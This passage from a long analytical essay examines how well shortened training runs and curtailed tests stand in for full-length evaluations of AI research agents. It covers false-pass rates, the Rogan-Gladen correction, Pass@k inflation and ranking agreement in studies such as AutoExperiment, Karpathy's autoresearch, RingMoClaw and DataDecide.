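Or the 92 cases may be individual experimental results, not whole attempts. A task with one missing function has 6.08 experiments on average, so 92 results would correspond to about 15 attempts. That would explain both puzzles, since single results match more often than complete sets do. This is only a guess, but if it's right, false passes could be rarer among whole attempts than among results, and false failures more common, because an attempt passes only if all its results match. The evidence would also be weaker, because results from the same attempt tend to be right or wrong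 together.

### How much shorter were the curtailed tests?

Kim and colleagues report that the curtailed experiments took "significantly less time and compute resources", but they don't give running times for the comparison or say which experiments they shortened and by how much. They print only one task in full, which uses a single epoch on 10 images, and it may not be typical.

The original papers can't supply the missing lengths. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, training with the extra loss function took 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC 2007 but only 10 on COCO 2014, a larger collection of photographs. A one-epoch run would therefore cut the number of epochs by a factor of 50 in one case and 10 in the other, before any cut in the number of images. In addition, AutoExperiment's code comes from reproduction studies, in which other researchers repeated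 the original work, possibly with shorter training. The "full" test is whatever full-length experiment Kim and colleagues ran from that code.

The instructions that Kim and colleagues published with their code list a limit of 1,800 seconds for the agent's work on a task, which gives a rough upper limit for the short runs. If they used this limit throughout, a task with the average 6.08 experiments would allow just under five minutes per experiment, even if the agent spent no time reading or writing code. The time saved can't be calculated without the length of the full runs.

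The missing list of shortened experiments also makes the agreement figure harder to interpret. Some experiments may have been quick enough to run in full, in which case the curtailed and full tests would be the same run and would almost always agree. If this was true of 30 of the 92 cases, and all six disagreements came from the other 62, the agreement for shortened experiments would be 90.3% (56 of 62). If it was true of half the cases, the agreement would be 87.0% (40 of 46).

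It's also unclear how often two full tests of the same code would agree. Random variation can push a correct result outside the tolerance in a test of any length, so curtailment may not have caused all six disagreements. Running the full test twice on each attempt would have given a baseline. If two full runs disagreed on 4 of the 92 attempts, for example, most of the curtailed test's apparent errors could be due to random variation.

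The later publication record doesn't answer these questions. The abstract of the version that Kim and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026 doesn't mention the comparison between curtailed and full tests. The instructions in their code repository explain how to rerun the paper's five main sets of experiments, including those on removing more functions and on the choice of prompting method, but include no command for repeating the comparison.

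## Does high precision carry over to harder tasks and other agents?

Kim and colleagues measured a precision of 95.9% for one agent on tasks with one missing function, in a sample where about half the attempts were correct. AutoExperiment also includes tasks with two to five missing functions, and other agents' attempts at these succeed far less often. When correct attempts are rarer, precision usually falls, even if the shortened test still rejects the same share of faulty code.

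### Precision depends on the pass rate

Let *p* be the full-test pass rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-pass rate. A share *rp* of all attempts is correct and passes the curtailed test. Another share, *f*(1 − *p*), is faulty and passes anyway. Precision is the correct part of the total:

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

Doctors use the same formula to calculate the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this chance the positive predictive value.

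The reconstructed counts from AutoExperiment's validation give *r* = 0.922 and *f* = 0.049. If 55% of 1,000 attempts passed the full test, the curtailed test would accept about 507 of the 550 correct ones and 22 of the 450 faulty ones, so 96% of its passes would be right. If only 2% of the attempts were correct, it would accept about 18 of the 20 correct ones and 48 of the 980 faulty ones, so only 28% of its passes would be right.

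The middle column of the table uses the estimated false-pass rate, and the outer columns use the ends of its 95% interval. Recall is 92.2% throughout the table.

| Full-test pass rate | Precision if *f* = 1.3% | Precision if *f* = 4.9% | Precision if *f* = 16.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| 35% | 97% | 91% | 76% |
| 10% | 89% | 68% | 39% |
| 2% | 59% | 28% | 10% |

These figures are an illustration, because *r* and *f* may change on harder tasks. But they show that two false passes among 41 faulty attempts are much weaker evidence about precision on hard tasks than on easy ones. The uncertainty about *f* leaves precision within a range of 12 percentage points at a pass rate of 55%, and 49 points at a pass rate of 2%.

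### Estimating the full-test pass rate

Agents' pass rates on AutoExperiment drop steeply when a second function is missing. Kim and colleagues tested four agents on 85 tasks with one missing function and a random sample of 94 tasks with two. The agents scored 27.1% to 36.5% on the first set and 2.1% to 9.6% on the second. With five missing functions, most agents had pass rates close to zero.

These are curtailed pass rates, which include false passes and leave out false failures. If *q* is the curtailed pass rate, then

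*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks on which one language model grades another's answers.

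For AutoExperiment, the correction gives:

| Agent | One missing, reported | One missing, corrected | Two missing, reported | Two missing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 36% | 9.6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 35% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 31% | 9.6% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 25% | 2.1% | −3% |

The correction barely changes the scores with one missing function, because false passes and false failures nearly cancel out. They cancel exactly when *p* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *r*), which is about 38%. The curtailed test overstates success rates below that and understates those above it. With two missing functions, the correction cuts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score almost in half, so its real decline from one missing function to two may have been steeper than reported.

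For a much stronger agent, false failures become the main problem. An agent that solved 90% of the tasks would score only about 83% on the curtailed test, if *r* and *f* stayed the same. Precision would be over 99%, but 42% of the rejected attempts would be correct.

The corrected figures are also very uncertain. The interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a range of 0% to 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 5%. About half of that uncertainty comes from the small number of faulty attempts used to estimate *f*, and testing the agent on more tasks wouldn't reduce that half. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage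 points, partly because the test's false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

### What a negative pass rate means

GPT-4o-mini's estimated solve rate of −3% is impossible. As Edwards and colleagues explain, a negative estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed pass rate, whatever the true solve rate is. With a false-pass rate of 4.9%, even an agent that solved nothing would be expected to pass between four and five of the 94 tasks. GPT-4o-mini passed two. Even if both were false passes, the false-pass rate in this sample was only 2.1%, less than half the rate in the validation.

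That could be luck. If the underlying false-pass rate were still 4.9% and GPT-4o-mini solved nothing, the chance of two or fewer passes would be about 16%. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave GPT-4o the code without the research paper, and with four missing functions they report "complete failure". If this means GPT-4o passed none of the 100 tasks they used at that level, a false-pass rate of 4.9% is hard to believe, since the chance of no false passes in 100 faulty attempts would be under 1%. So the curtailed test probably rejects a larger share of faulty attempts when four functions are missing.

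Other studies have also produced negative estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets them to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which studies whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative. One of the two error rates used to calculate them was estimated from only three labelled examples, and the study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results. Setting a negative estimate to zero gives a possible value but doesn't correct the error rates that produced it. If *f* is too high for GPT-4o-mini, it may also be too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimate of 5% looks plausible.

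### Why the error rates change with the task

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, describing a test by its *sensitivity*, which corresponds to recall, and its *specificity*, which corresponds to 1 − *f*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) argues that these are rarely stable properties of a test. Most diseases come in degrees, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the dividing line between ill and healthy, so its error rates depend on the share of borderline cases in the group, which may differ between a hospital and the general population. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* instead presents the usual textbook view that both properties are stable, and that only the probability that a positive or negative result is correct changes as a disease becomes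 rarer.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the effect with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compared infected patients from one hospital clinic with people from another, the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients are infected, these figures imply that 78% of positive results are right. But in a general population, the test's sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%, so only 50% of positive results are right. Adjusting the hospital study for the lower infection rate, as the table of precisions above does for pass rates, would not have accounted for the drop in sensitivity and specificity.

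The borderline cases in AutoExperiment are attempts whose full-length results fall just inside or outside the 5% tolerance. A tiny difference between the short and long runs can change the verdict on them, whereas code that trains the model in the wrong direction will usually fail both tests. How the shortened test performs on harder tasks depends on whether near misses or serious errors of this kind become more common.

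There are good reasons to expect fewer false passes with two missing functions than with one. Every result must match, and the average number of experiments rises from 6.08 to 8.69. If the experiments were independent checks, the false-pass rate would fall from 4.9% to 1.3% (0.049 to the power 8.69/6.08), and recall would fall from 92% to 89%. An agent may also get both functions badly wrong, which is easier to detect than one small mistake. In medicine, too, a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

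But the extra experiments help only if they run the faulty code. Suppose an agent writes one of two missing functions correctly and makes a subtle mistake in the other. Experiments that use only the correct function will match despite the mistake. Near misses like this could make up a larger share of failures when there are two functions to write, because the agent has two chances to make a small mistake. That would raise the false-pass rate.

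Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 9 of the 94 tasks with two missing functions. How many of those passes were real depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumption about tasks with two missing functions | Recall | False-pass rate | Corrected pass rate | Real passes among the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every experiment is an independent check | 89% | 1.3% | 9% | about 8 |
| The error rates don't change | 92% | 4.9% | 5% | about 5 |
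| Near misses become more common (invented rate) | 92% | 8% | 2% | about 2 |

The results from GPT-4o-mini, and from GPT-4o without the paper, make the possibility in the last row less likely, but they don't rule it out for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because a stronger agent may make different mistakes. Running the full test on those nine attempts would show whether it is true, but Kim and colleagues report a comparison with the full test only for tasks with one missing function.

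### Agents that fail in different ways

The validation used only attempts by GPT-4o. Another agent could have a quite different false-pass rate, even on the same tasks, because the rate depends partly on how often an agent's code crashes. Code that crashes fails both tests, so it can't produce a false pass. Kim and colleagues found that the first version of the agents' code crashed 69.4% of the time, and that many runs never recovered. If, hypothetically, 25 of the 41 faulty attempts in the validation never produced any results, both false passes came from the other 16, a rate of 12.5%. An agent that debugs its code until it runs, but makes the same subtle mistakes, could then have a false-pass rate closer to 12.5% than to the 4.9% found across all 41.

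Research on ordinary programming tests has found a similar pattern. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined solutions by 17 models to the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, using the benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests as the standard. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong solutions and 31% of GPT-4o's. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and this false-pass rate was 0.97. Iyengar concludes that evaluators should remeasure a check's error rates whenever they change the model that writes the solutions.

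*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the opposite, that weaker models produce more false positives on the same benchmark. Both findings can be true, because the paper describes the share of passing solutions that are wrong (1 minus the precision), and weaker models also write fewer correct solutions. Suppose two models have full-test pass rates of 5% and 85%, false-pass rates of 1.5% and 31%, and perfect recall (the numbers are invented). Then 22% of the weaker model's passes are wrong, compared with 5% of the stronger model's, even though the stronger model's wrong solutions are about twenty times as likely to pass.

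Differences of this kind can reverse a comparison between agents, even when the overall precision looks good. In this invented example, recall is 92.2% for both agents:

| | Full-test pass rate | False-pass rate | Curtailed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, whose failures are mostly crashes | 38% | 1% | 35.7% |
| Agent B, whose failures are mostly near misses | 35% | 9% | 38.1% |

Agent A is better, but agent B scores higher on the shortened test. If both agents make the same number of attempts, the precision across all attempts is 91%, so an evaluator who checked only that figure would not notice that the ranking is wrong. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same 5% false-pass rate for both agents widens agent B's false lead from 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

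Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more extreme case in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and a third model graded the answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind. The grader was far worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and for Gemma *r* − *f* was only 0.09. Because the correction divides by *r* − *f*, a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In AutoExperiment's validation *r* − *f* was 0.87, so the correction would magnify such a mistake by only about 15%. A reversal as large as Fiedler's is therefore unlikely, but the scores of AutoExperiment's agents are so close that a much smaller error could reverse their ranking.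 Claude 3.7 Sonnet led GPT-4o by one task out of 85 when one function was missing, and by one out of 94 when two were missing.

On crowded leaderboards, a few false passes can change many positions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software-repair tasks, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect repairs. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. (The 5.2% is a share of tasks, so it isn't comparable with AutoExperiment's false-pass rate of 4.9%, which is a share of faulty attempts.)

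### False passes when an agent gets several tries

Evaluators often let an agent try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt passes. With five attempts, this score is called Pass@5. It gives faulty code five chances to slip through. If each wrong attempt has a 4.9% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five does is

1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵ ≈ 22%.

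With ten attempts it would be 39%. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads the paper in the same way every time will write nearly the same faulty function, and the shortened test will accept all five versions or none. In that extreme case, the chance stays at 4.9%. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence.

In AutoExperiment, allowing five attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's score on tasks with one missing function from 35.3% to 48.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31.8% to 42.2%. Kim and colleagues see this as room for improvement, because a perfect method of choosing among the five attempts would achieve the higher score. But attempts counted as correct if they passed the shortened test, so some of the gain may come from false passes.

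For GPT-4o, the increase is 11 tasks, from 30 to 41 out of 85. Suppose that it couldn't solve any of the other 55 tasks and that its errors were independent. Four more attempts at each would then give an 18% chance of a false pass per task, or about 10 false passes, which could account for nearly the whole increase. If GPT-4o instead repeated the same mistakes each time, false passes would account for none of it. Assuming that all 55 tasks were beyond GPT-4o is surely too pessimistic, because agents behave randomly enough to solve some tasks on a later try. Still, we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the increase comes from correct solutions.

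Iyengar derives a formula for a similar procedure, in which someone picks at random from the attempts that passed. If every attempt at a given task has the same chance *p* of being correct, and attempts at the task are independent, the chance of ending up with a correct solution after *k* attempts is

precision × [1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*],

where *q* is again the chance of passing the curtailed test. As *k* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, and the chance of success approaches the precision for that task. More attempts can't raise it any further. With AutoExperiment's error rates, the limit is 91% for a task that the agent solves 35% of the time and 28% for one that it solves 2% of the time. For a task that it never solves, the limit is zero, and any attempt that passes is a false pass.

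Tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so the first few attempts find most of the real solutions. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of 128 mathematics problems on an average try. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96%, but they solved only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Later attempts go mostly to hard problems like those, where a pass is more likely to be false.

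Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect by having human experts check mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. Among problems that needed two attempts to yield both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The share was 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two language models that checked accepted solutions also found more errors on the harder problems, but the error rates they reported were only about a quarter to a half of those the experts found.

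The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a false pass does. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 solutions per HumanEval problem with each of several models, and simulated a user who accepts the first solution that passes the benchmark's original tests. The user gained one point for accepting a correct solution and lost a fixed number of points for accepting a wrong one. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though making more attempts did not itself reduce the score. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

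## Does a short training run rank solutions as the full run would?

A matching test needs a reference solution, which an agent trying to beat the best known model doesn't have. The agent can only try changes, give each a short training run and keep those that score well. This works if short runs rank the changes roughly as full-length runs would. In the studies that have compared the two, short runs identified most harmful changes but often misranked changes that performed about equally well.

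### Three measures of agreement

Suppose an evaluator trains five solutions twice, once briefly and once in full, and measures the accuracy of the resulting models (the numbers are invented):

| Solution | Full-run accuracy | Full-run rank | Short-run accuracy | Short-run rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1 | 52% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 82% | 2 | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 76% | 3 | 55% | 1 | 4 |
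| D | 74% | 4 | 41% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 30% | 5 | 0 |

*Rank correlation* (Spearman's rho) depends only on the differences in rank, *d*. For *n* solutions without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here the squares add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

The *share of pairs ordered correctly* is easier to interpret. Five solutions form ten pairs, and the short run gets eight of them right. Its two mistakes are to put C above A and above B. A random order would get half the pairs right on average. (Kendall's tau, another common measure, is the same share stretched to a scale from −1 to 1, which here gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.)

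An evaluator who will use only one solution cares most about the *loss from choosing the short run's winner*. C wins the short run but reaches 76% after full training, while A reaches 84%, so the loss is 8 percentage points. Choosing at random would lose 8.8 points on average. The short run is therefore almost useless for picking a winner in this example, despite its rank correlation of 0.7. It would work much better for drawing up a shortlist, because an evaluator who trained the short run's top two solutions in full would find A.

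Suppose instead that the short run had made its mistakes at the bottom of the ranking, placing E third, above C and D, but keeping the other solutions in order. The rank correlation would still be 0.7 and the share of correct pairs 80%, but the loss would be zero.

With more solutions, these two measures can be even higher when the short run picks a bad solution. A short run of 20 solutions could put the worst one first, leave the other 19 in the right order, and still have a rank correlation of 0.71 and 90% of pairs correct. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calls the loss from a bad choice *regret* and proves a related result for ordinary (Pearson) correlation. When an evaluator uses proxy scores to pick a winner on each task from 15 or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 between those scores and real outcomes doesn't rule out the largest possible regret.

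The average result is much better than that worst case. If short-run and full-run scores have a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation *r*, picking the solution that scores best in the short run gains, on average, *r* times as much over a random pick as picking the one that scores best in the full run. Viola cites a 1949 paper by Brogden that found this proportional relation in the selection of job applicants.

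### Karpathy's 700 experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew wide attention with autoresearch, a system in which an agent repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model. Every run of the public version lasts exactly five minutes, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List). The score is the model's error on text it didn't train on. If the error falls, the agent keeps its edit; otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

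*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog's account of Karpathy's post, the small model had a depth of 12 and the larger one a depth of 24, and the time the larger one needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The changes were mostly routine repairs, such as adding a missing multiplier in the attention mechanism, regularizing an unregularized part of the model, and adjusting the optimizer. In a Hacker News comment, Karpathy wrote that a second round of autoresearch cut the time from 1.8 to 1.65 hours.

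This is good evidence that short runs can lead to real improvements. But the published 11% for the larger model is the combined effect of all 20 changes, and many mixes of good and bad changes would produce it. If every change helped equally, each would have cut the training time by about 0.6%. The total would be about the same if 12 changes each cut the time by 1.5% and the other 8 each lengthened it by 0.8% (0.985¹² × 1.008⁸ ≈ 0.89). Telling these cases apart would require training the larger model with each change removed in turn, or adding the changes one at a time. Karpathy described the changes as additive, according to gu-log, which makes it less likely that many of them were harmful.

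Some bad or useless changes probably did get through, because an agent that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes be lucky. Suppose that none of 700 changes had any effect and that scores varied only at random from run to run. An agent that keeps every change whose score beats the best so far would still keep

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

of them on average. Luck alone can't explain the result, since the larger model really did train faster, but it could easily account for a few of the 20.

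Less is known about the roughly 680 discarded changes. The success of the kept changes is evidence of the short runs' precision, but not of their recall, the share of helpful changes they caught. A change that slows learning at first and pays off later would fail a five-minute run. A useful change might also fail if it came after a lucky one, because it would have to beat the lucky score. If only 5% of the discarded changes would have helped in a full run, the agent missed 34 improvements, more than it found. In an earlier run the agent kept 15 changes out of 83, and a caption on Garry's List calls the others "correctly discarded", but only full-length runs of those changes could show whether they were.

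Karpathy's test changed the size of the model as well as the length of training. This suits his purpose, because he expects AI companies to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", as he wrote in a post that Kahn quotes. But changing both makes the result weaker evidence about the effect of shortening training alone, since a change might carry over to longer training but not to a larger model, or the other way round.

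### Five minutes against two hours

A calibration study can answer the question that autoresearch leaves open by giving every candidate a long run, however it did in the short one. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, did this with a program adapted from autoresearch. The models have about 8.6 million parameters and learn to predict the next character in SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text.

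Wijaya drew 20 architectures at random from options that included 3 to 8 layers, different widths and numbers of attention heads, and four activation functions. Each architecture was trained once for 5 minutes and once for 2 hours, 24 times as long. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. The rank correlation between the 5-minute and 2-hour scores was 0.54 (*p* = 0.014).

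The *p*-value means that a correlation this far from zero would be unlikely if the short runs contained no information about the long ones. It doesn't mean that the correlation is high, or that 20 architectures are enough to measure it well. The usual approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the short run could be anything from nearly useless to quite good at ranking architectures as the full run would.

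If the scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.54 means that about 69% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. It also corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.56, so picking the five-minute winner would bring a little over half the gain of picking the true best.

Wijaya concludes that the five-minute run is "suitable for identifying large improvements but not for fine-grained ranking". The correlation alone can't establish this, because it doesn't show which architectures changed places. But we would expect it if the short run's errors are about the same size for every architecture, since a given error is more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one.

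The same reasoning suggests that 0.54 may be too high for the changes an agent makes. Randomly chosen architectures differ a lot. For example, a 3-layer model is easy to tell from an 8-layer one. An agent that edits an already good program produces much more similar candidates. If the short run's errors stayed the same size but the candidates' two-hour results were half as spread out, then on the bell-curve assumption the rank correlation would drop to about 0.31 and the share of correctly ordered pairs to about 60%.

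Wijaya's main experiment depended on differences of this kind. On SMILES strings, an agent that could change only hyperparameters reached an average best score of 0.581 bits per byte, and one that could also change the architecture reached 0.586. This gap of less than 1% was measured only in five-minute runs. Wijaya averaged over several searches, which reduces random error but doesn't help if five-minute runs systematically favour models that learn quickly.

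The calibration also covers only molecules. In the same study, architecture changes had their largest measured benefit on English text, where they accounted for 81% of the total improvement. It is unknown whether five-minute runs rank architectures for English text better or worse than for molecules.

### Harmful changes to object detectors

*RingMoClaw* is a system of agents that improves models for analysing satellite and aerial images. It gives each proposed change a five-minute training run and scores it on how much accuracy improves and how stable training is. A change goes on to full training only if it improves accuracy, scores above a threshold and passes a review by a separate language model.

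In *RingMoClaw*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the five-minute runs on an object-detection task, in which the model finds and labels things such as aircraft and tugboats. They gave ten candidate changes, including some that the system would normally have rejected, both a five-minute run and full training. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. mAP50 counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 50%, and mAP50:95 averages over that threshold and stricter ones.

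The rank correlation between the short-run and full-run gains was 0.64 for mAP50:95 and 0.59 for mAP50, the measure Kang and colleagues use for their main detection results. With ten candidates, the 95% interval for 0.64 runs from about 0 to 0.9. The reported *p*-value of 0.03 fits a one-sided test, which counts only positive correlations as evidence. A two-sided test like Wijaya's would give just over 0.05. A correlation of 0.64 among ten candidates could occur even if the short run ranked first a change that came eighth in the full run.

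The five-minute runs did better at identifying changes that made the detector worse than the baseline. They flagged five changes as harmful, and all five turned out to be harmful after full training. One more harmful change escaped. Kang and colleagues report this as a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.83, but the "positive" class here is a bad solution, whereas in AutoExperiment's comparison it was a good one. The counts implied by their figures make it possible to convert one into the other:

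| | Not harmful after full training | Harmful after full training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the five-minute run | 4 | 1 (false pass) | 5 |
| Flagged by the five-minute run | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

With good solutions as the positive class, precision is 4 out of 5 (80%), recall is 4 out of 4 (100%), and the false-pass rate is 1 in 6 (17%). In this sample, every rejection was correct, but one of the five changes that passed the five-minute run was harmful.

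| Measure | Count | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged changes that were harmful | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| Harmful changes that the short run caught | 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| Passing changes that were not harmful | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |

The sample is small, but the result is probably not luck. If the five-minute run had flagged five of the ten changes at random, the chance that all five would be harmful is 6 in 252, or 2.4%. But telling whether a change is better or worse than the baseline is easier than ranking changes, and a seriously harmful change may be detectable within minutes.

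Passing the short run did not guarantee progress in practice either. Changes were supposed to pass the five-minute check before full training, but two of the seven rounds in the system's main run on this task brought no improvement over the previous round.

### A loop that ended below its baseline

Kang and colleagues also compared their system with Karpathy's autoresearch on four kinds of image analysis. They describe autoresearch as a simple loop in which one agent makes a change, tests it in a short run, and keeps or discards it. The table gives the change from the baseline model, in percentage points:

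| Task and measure | Autoresearch | RingMoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, mAP50 | −3.50 | +1.84 |
| Scene classification, accuracy | +1.00 | +1.79 |
| Semantic segmentation, mean overlap | +1.02 | +2.70 |
| Change detection, F-score | −0.98 | +1.01 |

After 20 rounds on object detection, the loop had lowered mAP50 from 47.3% to 43.8%. If each change it kept had raised the short-run score, as the method requires, the short runs led it to a worse model than it started with. The success of a bundle of changes like Karpathy's doesn't rule out this failure. However, the same kind of loop produced gains of about one point on two of the other tasks.

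The comparison calls for caution because Kang and colleagues ran the rival method themselves, against their own system, on image tasks that Karpathy didn't design it for. RingMoClaw's gain of 1.84 points on object detection comes from the best of three runs. It is also unclear how short the loop's training runs were. Its 20 rounds took 13.45 hours, an average of 40 minutes each, so either the runs lasted longer than five minutes or much of the time was spent on other work.

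RingMoClaw differs from the simple loop in many ways. It trains promising changes in full before building on them, but it also has a second language model that reviews plans and results, and a memory of earlier experiments. The system reached 47.43% without the reviewer and 47.53% without the memory and the outside knowledge it draws on. Both are only slightly above the baseline of 47.30%, so full training alone probably doesn't explain RingMoClaw's gain. But it may explain why these versions didn't fall below the baseline as the simple loop did.

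### Choosing training data with small models

Much larger samples exist for a related decision, the choice of text for training a language model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They ranked the datasets by the models' average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and checked whether the smaller models gave the same ranking as the 1-billion-parameter models. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

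The main measure was the share of pairs ordered correctly, which Magnusson and colleagues call *decision accuracy*. Results from models with 150 million parameters gave the correct order for about 80% of the 300 pairs. On the bell-curve assumption, 80% corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8. That is clearly higher than the estimates from Wijaya and from Kang and colleagues, although the intervals around those estimates include 0.8 or come very close to it.

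Magnusson and colleagues reduced both the size of the models and the length of training. Their 150-million-parameter models were about an eighth of the size of the largest ones and trained on 15 billion tokens (pieces of text) instead of 100 billion, which reduced the computing to about 2%. Because the models were smaller too, these are not strictly curtailed experiments. But the study also saved each model at intermediate points in its training, and a model partway through a long run is much closer to a curtailed experiment. For the same amount of computing, decisions based on these unfinished models were as good as those based on smaller, fully trained ones. This suggests that shortening a run need not be worse than shrinking the model, at least for choosing data.

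The amount of computing needed for a good decision depended heavily on the benchmark. Scores from very small models were enough to rank the datasets on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the ranking was little better than chance until the evaluators used partly trained versions of the largest models.

The choice of score mattered too. Small models fail almost every programming problem, so counting correct answers gives nearly the same result for every dataset. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model gets anything right. This score raised the share of dataset pairs ordered correctly on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. It didn't help predict the large models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

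They explain these differences with two quantities, the *noise* between runs that differ only in their random seed and the *spread* between datasets. A benchmark ranks datasets well when the spread is large compared with the noise. On most benchmarks, full 1-billion-parameter runs on the same dataset had a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets. With that much noise, if two datasets truly differed by 1 point and an evaluator trained one full-length model on each, the better dataset would come out ahead only about 64% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging three full runs per dataset. Wijaya trained each architecture once at each length, so some of the disagreement between the 5-minute and 2-hour rankings may come from noise in the 2-hour runs.

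Some of the remaining errors are real reversals, where one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. A ranking at a single size can't predict these. Measuring several sizes and extending the trend might, but Magnusson and colleagues tested eight ways of doing this, and none gave better decisions than single-size ranking with the same amount of compute.

An accuracy of 80% doesn't show how good the chosen dataset would be, so Viola checked this using the published DataDecide results. At each of the 13 smaller sizes, Viola picked the dataset with the highest average score. The chosen dataset was within one percentage point of the best one for only 4 of the 13 sizes. The best and worst datasets differed by 7.6 points, so a loss of more than one point is substantial.

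A much higher decision accuracy would not have guaranteed a good choice either. A ranking that puts the worst of the 25 datasets first and all the others in the right order gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 92%. No smaller size scored above 89%.

### The comparisons side by side

The studies reduced different things and measured agreement in different ways, so their results can't be placed on a single scale. The last row of the table shows the AgentHPOBench comparison by Huai and colleagues.

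| Study and design | Cut | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijaya: each architecture trained for both lengths | Training time, from 2 hours to 5 minutes | 20 random architectures for molecular strings | Rank correlation 0.54 (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.8) |
| Kang and colleagues: each change tested at both lengths | Training time, from the full budget to 5 minutes | 10 changes to an object detector | Rank correlation 0.64 (about 0 to 0.9); 5 of 6 harmful changes caught, no false alarms |
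| Kang and colleagues: keep-or-discard loop against their own system | Training time, by an unclear amount | 20 rounds of object detection | Final model 3.5 points of mAP50 below the baseline |
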